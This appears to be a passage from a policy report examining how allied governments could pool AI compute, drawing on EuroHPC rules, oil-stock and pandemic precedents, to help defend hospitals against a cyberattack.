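The biggest difference between the fast and slow cases is whether an organisation already existed. In 1917–18 the Allies decided to create a shipping council, which first met more than three months later. In 2026 the IEA already had members, data, voting rules and a staff that could call a meeting, so governments only had to agree on an amount. The IEA also trains officials every two years with invented crises, partly because the people who handled the last real one have often moved to other jobs.

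Governments also agreed more readily when they kept command of their own resources, as they did under the shipping boards and in the stock releases. The system that could have required one member to send oil to another has never been used outside a test. But a member that keeps command can fall behind on its promise, as the United States did with British imports in 1943. Specific national pledges make such shortfalls easier to notice, as the IEA's members learned after setting a vague group target in 1979.

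Sharing was also easier when a country had supplies it could give up without hurting anyone at home. Japan could offer 80 million barrels of oil within days because it had stored them for that purpose. The Europeans had no spare ships in 1918, so helping the American army meant importing less themselves, and they agreed only after months of comparing one another's needs.

Finally, companies need legal protection for the specific things governments will ask them to do. American oil companies had a legal defence for sharing oil but not for planning a stock release, and Congress took more than seven years after the Gulf War to correct this. A cloud company asked to displace its customers to make room for an ally's hospitals would have the same worry, and its lawyers would want it resolved before the company acted.

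## Whether allies could pool AI compute in a crisis

The International Energy Agency could agree on an oil release in a day because its members already had rules, data and staff. Allied governments have nothing comparable for AI compute, and the closest thing is European.

### Europe's shared supercomputers

The EU, national governments and private partners buy supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). ERA Portal Austria (2026) counts 19 "AI factories" in Europe's network. These combine AI supercomputers with help for the researchers and companies that use them.

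Time on the machines is divided according to who paid for them. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), the EU can hold up to 50% of the time on the largest machines and up to 35% on mid-range ones. The host government, or the group of governments that shares the machine, gets the rest. Researchers and companies normally apply for the EU's share through public calls. IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* lists separate routes for testing software, larger projects and extremely demanding ones.

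If the EU asks, EuroHPC's executive director must grant direct access, without a competition or review, for emergencies and crisis management or for cases that the EU considers essential to its security and defence. An attack on European hospitals would clearly qualify.

The rule sets no deadline, however, and leaves the practical conditions to EuroHPC's Governing Board. It also appears in an article about the EU's share of computing time, so it probably doesn't cover the host government's share. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) puts JUPITER, the network's most powerful machine, at about 24,000 H100 equivalents. The EU could therefore direct at most 12,000 of them. The defenders in the hospital case need about 12,500, so a single emergency of that size would use up the EU's entire share of JUPITER.

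The Governing Board has already used a related power to reserve computing time for projects that are strategic for the EU. It chose Destination Earth, a project to build a detailed computer model of the planet, in EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024). But that project could plan its needs a year ahead. *HPC for Urgent Decision-Making*, a white paper from the European supercomputing association ETP4HPC, points out that ordinary access procedures are too slow for emergency teams, which have to start work and change their demands as events unfold. The *Urgent Computing Policy recommendations whitepaper* (2024) proposes a protocol for urgent access to the largest machines and considers how to pay for it.

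EuroHPC also plans much larger sites called AI gigafactories, each with at least 75,000 H100 equivalents. Governments needed more time to settle their budgets, so EuroHPC extended one of the two tender deadlines to February 2027. The sites can't help in a crisis until they are built, and public bodies will control only part of each one's capacity. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) lets the EU pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and national governments must at least match its contribution. If both paid 17% at a site with 100,000 chips, each would get computing time equal to 17,000 chips, and the private consortium would control the other 66,000.

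The 2026 regulation lets the Governing Board write access rules for security projects at gigafactories, but it doesn't repeat the executive director's duty to grant computing time in an emergency. Governments may also voluntarily give EuroHPC some of their own computing time. This literally pools capacity, although the regulation intends that time mainly for start-ups and small companies.

Countries outside the EU could ask for help too. The Governing Board can grant supercomputer time to users in any country if it finds good reason, so Europe could give American hospitals time on its machines. But the tender asks gigafactory operators to shield their sites from the laws of non-EU countries, so the US government would have to request capacity there instead of ordering it.

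### What Pax Silica commits its members to

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals and energy to chips and data centers. According to Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies*, the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed its declaration in Washington in December 2025. India joined later, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced in June that the Commission had signed for the EU. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported nine new signatories that week, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported ten. MLex also reported that nearly three dozen countries signed a separate statement favouring growth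 over strict regulation of AI.

The original declaration is non-binding, according to the *Pax Silica* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The State Department has nonetheless begun to treat it as a test of loyalty. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft letter warning 35 countries that they can't join both the American initiative and China's rival one. The letter calls a signature "a commitment", but the penalty for breaking it is exclusion from shared investment opportunities.

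None of these accounts mentions lending compute in an emergency. A Pax Silica member could apparently keep all its chips for itself during an attack without breaking a promise. Membership might still help governments reach each other at the start of a crisis, because officials in about two dozen countries now have regular contacts on AI infrastructure.

### Other agreements between allies

Bilateral agreements on compute mostly concern research and investment. In January 2024, for example, Britain and Canada agreed to explore ways of giving each other's researchers and companies affordable access to compute, but the agreement sets aside no chips for emergencies.

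NATO has accepted since 2014 that a serious cyberattack could trigger its collective defence clause. In 2023 it launched a service through which members can help one another respond to major cyber incidents, but it has published no arrangement for lending AI chips. The EU's Cybersecurity Reserve goes a little further by paying private companies to be ready to help, and officials must answer a government's request within 48 hours. These companies supply experts, so a government that needed chips would still have to find its own.

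The best precedent for pooling compute is the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which the White House, the US Department of Energy and IBM launched in March 2020. Laboratories, universities and companies offered free time on their machines, and a panel of experts matched research proposals to owners willing to run them. British and Swiss institutions joined in May. The consortium eventually had about 40 members and supported more than 100 projects.

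It could start quickly because owners kept control of their machines and the work involved few secrets. Cyber defence would be harder. Scientists looking for drugs could wait several days for the panel, but cyber defenders may not be able to, and their results could also be used to attack targets such as hospitals.

#### The Compute Coalition

*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), makes the fullest case for allied cooperation on compute. It argues that no democracy can build all the AI infrastructure it needs alone, and proposes a loose network of partners without a formal organisation. Members would speed up approval of one another's investments, secure supplies of critical minerals, do joint safety research and agree on common rules for reporting incidents.

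Most of the paper is about building data centers faster. In its financial model of ten countries, delay matters more than electricity prices or taxes. A typical project takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States and 42 months in Germany. Faster building would eventually give allies more chips to share, but it wouldn't help with an attack next week.

The paper does not propose sharing chips in a crisis. It says that responses to AI crises "will fall to those with the ability and the will to act". This is a fair prediction of what would happen without a plan, but it leaves open how an ally with the will to act but too few chips would get help. Phillips-Robins and colleagues do warn that foreign providers could restrict a country's access to compute when it needs it most.

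### From the first call to the first job

Suppose the attack on hospitals reaches the Netherlands, and the Dutch government asks Norway and the United States for 5,000 GB200 chips for a month.

The governments first have to agree that there is an emergency. Dutch security officials could send technical evidence to their Norwegian and American counterparts within hours. Ministers might take longer to agree, especially if the evidence didn't yet show who was behind the attack. An agreed trigger, such as confirmation by two national cyber agencies, would save them from arguing over whether the attack was serious enough.

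Next, the allies need legal authority. Norway can compel companies to redistribute services in a supply crisis, but a crisis in the Netherlands probably wouldn't count, so the Norwegian government would probably ask Microsoft to volunteer chips at Narvik. The United States could use a rated order if the Defense Production Act were still in force, but officials would have no deadline for approving the Dutch request. If a company volunteers, no legal authority is needed, but the lawyers still have to deal with its other customers.

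The Dutch government could sign the contract quickly if it already has an account with the operator. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate a price of about $10 per hour for each new GB200 chip, and at that price the job would cost $36 million for 30 days. EU procurement law lets governments skip competitive bidding in an extreme emergency that they could not have foreseen. A government that has spent years planning for such an attack might struggle to meet that condition, so signing a framework contract beforehand would be safer. The hardest clause to negotiate would probably be the one on who compensates the customers that lose their chips.

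Permission to move the model could take minutes or months. The defenders could download an open-weight model at once. If they want a private American model, its developer has to agree, and the US government might require an export licence. Ordinary licence reviews can last up to 90 days. Using a model that the operator already serves from the Norwegian site would be much faster.

Data raise similar problems. Most hospital software is commercially sensitive but not classified, so its makers could let the defenders examine it. Classified evidence about the attackers would need a secure site and an agreement between governments on how to protect it. The Dutch could avoid much of this by keeping the classified evidence at home and sending only the software that needs repair.

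Some staff also need vetting, such as engineers with full access to the machines, who might be able to copy the defenders' work. A technician who replaces a broken fan doesn't have to see that work. New security clearances often take months, but allies can recognise one another's clearances, and an operator can limit the work to people who already have them.

Finally, someone has to decide whose work goes first. The Dutch request might arrive just before one from Denmark, while Norwegian hospitals are discovering the same flaw. Without a rule, ministers would have to compare how urgent the requests are while dealing with complaints from displaced customers. Once they decide, the operator can clear the machines, load the model and test it within a day or two.

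The times below are rough estimates for a request of this kind.

| Step | Without preparation | With an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that there is an emergency | 1–3 days | Hours |
| Find legal authority | Days if companies volunteer, otherwise weeks | Hours |
| Sign contracts and arrange payment | 1–3 weeks | Hours |
| Get permission to move the model and data | Hours to 3 months | Hours |
| Find or vet staff | Hours to several months | Hours |
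| Decide whose work goes first | Days for each dispute | Hours |
| Clear the chips and start work | 1–2 days | Under a day |

The middle five steps can happen at the same time, so the delay depends on the slowest of them:

Total time = time to agree on the emergency + the longest of the middle five steps + time to start the work

With an agreement, the three steps might take 12, 24 and 12 hours, or two days in total. Without one, they could take 3, 21 and 2 days, or almost four weeks, if the contract took three weeks, even for a request that used an open-weight model and security-cleared staff. Speeding up the contract would not help if the defenders also had to wait three months for a licence, so planners should start with the slowest step.

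### A common threat

The main argument for pooling is that allies would often face the same attack. Hospitals in different countries use many of the same operating systems, databases and medical devices. If a model in Virginia finds a flaw in one of these and writes a repair, hospitals in Rotterdam and Oslo can install it too. Unlike oil, a repair can be shared without leaving less for anyone else.

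Governments that work separately would waste much of their compute repeating each other's work. Suppose four allies each have 1,000 chips and need to check the same 1,000 programs. If they divide the list instead of each checking every program, they finish in about a quarter of the time. They don't have to lend each other chips, as long as they share the results.

Sharing results also carries risks, because attackers can use a description of a flaw to exploit it. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep such flaws secret to use them for spying. Allies would have to trust each other to send repairs promptly. Some work would remain local because hospitals configure their systems differently.

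Pooling would also be easier because the same few companies operate in most allied countries. An operator with sites in Virginia, Dublin and Narvik can use similar software at all of them, so the defenders could move their work without rebuilding it. Governments could reach much of the available capacity by negotiating with perhaps five companies. But those companies are mostly American, and an American order could take priority over their promises to allies. A fault in one company's software could also affect several countries at once.

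Capacity in several regions gives some protection against local failures. If attackers shut down the power supply around one data center, a site in another country could take over. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that global operators can move work to regions where demand is lower. This should help when it is night in one of the regions, but much less if every region is under attack.

### When every ally needs its chips

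Pooling works like insurance, which is most useful when members suffer losses at different times. Suppose each of ten allies can spare 1,000 chips and needs 5,000 if attacked. If only one is attacked, it can use its own 1,000 and borrow 4,000 from the others, who still have 5,000 to spare. If all ten are attacked at once, they need 50,000 and have 10,000, and moving chips between them would not reduce the shortage.

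Allies that all need chips at once could still divide the search for flaws, as in the previous example. Simultaneous demand is therefore a strong objection to lending chips for each country's separate work, but a much weaker objection to sharing a job whose results everyone can use.

Chips are also distributed very unevenly. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, all the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe together seem to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic. If each country pledged 1% of the AI compute on its soil, the United States would contribute 0.72 units on the earlier scale and the allied hosts assumed for that scale would contribute 0.12, so 86% of the pool would come from the United States.

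Such a pool would still be useful. Its 0.84 units are about 370,000 H100 equivalents, enough for roughly 30 jobs of the size in the hospital case. A 1% contribution would be a small burden for the United States, and it would protect American companies and forces that depend on allied hospitals, ports and power grids. But Washington could ruin the pool by withdrawing, while any other member's withdrawal would hardly matter. After the June 2026 cut-off, allies have good reason to worry about relying on the United States to stay in.

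### Masks and vaccines

The pandemic suggests that even close allies may keep scarce supplies for themselves. Germany banned most exports of masks and other protective equipment in early March 2020, and France took control of mask stocks within its borders. French authorities held up millions of masks that a Swedish company, Mölnlycke, was distributing from Lyon, including some for Spain and for Italy, which was then the worst-affected country in Europe.

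Mölnlycke was in much the same position as an American cloud company with chips in Dublin. The company might want to use them to help several countries, while Ireland might keep them for its own hospitals.

Supporters of pooling reply that hoarding eased once European governments began to buy together, but the timing only partly supports this. The European Commission opened its first joint tender for protective equipment at the end of February 2020 but received no suitable bids. It opened another for masks in mid-March. Germany dropped its export ban that month, before the jointly purchased masks had arrived. By then the EU had introduced controls on exports to countries outside the bloc and pressed members to let goods move within it. China was also producing far more masks, which made them less scarce.

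Vaccines are a better test, because joint purchasing began before there were any doses to hoard. Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands started negotiating together in June 2020, and the European Commission soon took over for the whole EU. Members then shared out most doses by population. This largely prevented a bidding war like the one over masks.

But joint purchasing did not stop the EU from restricting exports to others. In January 2021, after AstraZeneca said it would deliver far fewer doses than planned, the EU began requiring authorisation for vaccine exports. Italy used the system in March to stop about 250,000 doses from going to Australia. The United States kept nearly all its domestically made doses until that month, when it agreed to lend Mexico and Canada about 4 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine, which it had not yet authorised for its own population.

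The reply therefore holds only for countries inside a joint purchasing scheme. A European scheme might stop France and Germany from competing for the same chips, but it would give neither of them a claim on chips in Virginia. Compute would also be harder to share than masks in one respect. Factories multiplied mask production within weeks, whereas a new data center takes months or years to build.

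### What a standing agreement would need

A useful agreement would start with a narrow purpose, such as finding and repairing flaws in critical software. Members would be more willing to lend chips for this than for military operations or training new models. The agreement would also need an objective trigger and a default in favour of sharing, so that one hesitant government couldn't delay help by saying nothing.

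Each member would then pledge a specific amount. A pledge of "one percent of national compute" is too vague, because a chip in Dublin could count as both Irish and American. The pledge should name the operator, the site, the type of chip and how soon it could be made available. Operators would have to keep these details up to date.

Host governments would have to consent in advance to other members' work running in their territory, including work that the operator starts remotely. Their consent would remove the largest legal obstacle to redirecting compute, although a host could still break its promise and shut down the machines.

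The most difficult term is the lender's right to take its chips back. No government would promise to leave them with an ally while its own patients were dying. But if any domestic emergency allowed a recall, the pool would empty in the kind of attack it was meant for. A compromise would let lenders recall most of their pledge at 48 hours' notice but guarantee a tenth of it for the first two weeks. With the 1% pledges above, that tenth would be about 37,000 H100 equivalents, almost enough for three jobs the size of the one in the hospital case.

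Voting would be awkward because members would contribute unequally. At each gigafactory, the regulation gives governments votes in proportion to the money they contribute, and decisions about its public governance body need 75% of all votes. If a compute pool gave out all votes in proportion to chips and used the same threshold, the United States, with 86% of the chips, could decide everything alone. Equal votes would let small contributors allocate American compute, and Congress would probably reject that arrangement. With a fixed formula for the first weeks, fewer decisions would need a vote.

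Payment is easier. European air forces already exchange transport flights through ATARES, which uses the flying hour of a C-130 transport as its unit of account. A country that carries another's cargo earns hours it can claim later. A compute pool could use H100-hours in the same way, with cash payments to the private operators. Members would also need to protect those operators from claims by displaced customers, and most would have to change their laws to do so.

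The agreement should also settle which models the defenders may run, who may see the flaws they find, and how quickly members must share fixes. A yearly exercise could test all of this by moving a real job between two countries. It would show whether the contact list was out of date or the promised chips were already in use.

### Defence as a service

A simpler option is for the United States to run the defensive work itself and send its allies the results. A Dutch agency, for example, would submit the software its hospitals use. Models in Virginia would look for flaws and write fixes, and Dutch engineers would test and install them. The models' weights would stay in the United States, no foreign host would have to approve the work, and nobody would need to clear customers off machines in Norway.

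This could begin within a day or two if American companies or agencies were already doing the same work for American hospitals. Much of it would cost almost nothing extra, since allies often need the same repairs. For widely used software, it is probably a better first response than lending chips.

The allies would give up a good deal of control, however. They would have to show the United States the weaknesses in their own systems, and American intelligence agencies might be tempted to exploit those weaknesses. American hospitals would probably be served first whenever the queue grew long. The US government could also suspend the service during a dispute, and an ally that had let its own defensive teams shrink and had no alternative would then be worse off than before.

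An agreement could reduce these risks by reserving a share of the service for allies and requiring the United States to report every flaw it found in their software. It could not remove the risks, so allies would still need some capacity that works without American permission. In Europe, that could mean JUPITER, cleared staff and an open-weight model already tested on hospital software. Stanciuc notes that cheap Chinese open-weight models are catching up with private American ones, but a government might hesitate to let a Chinese model rewrite its hospitals' software.
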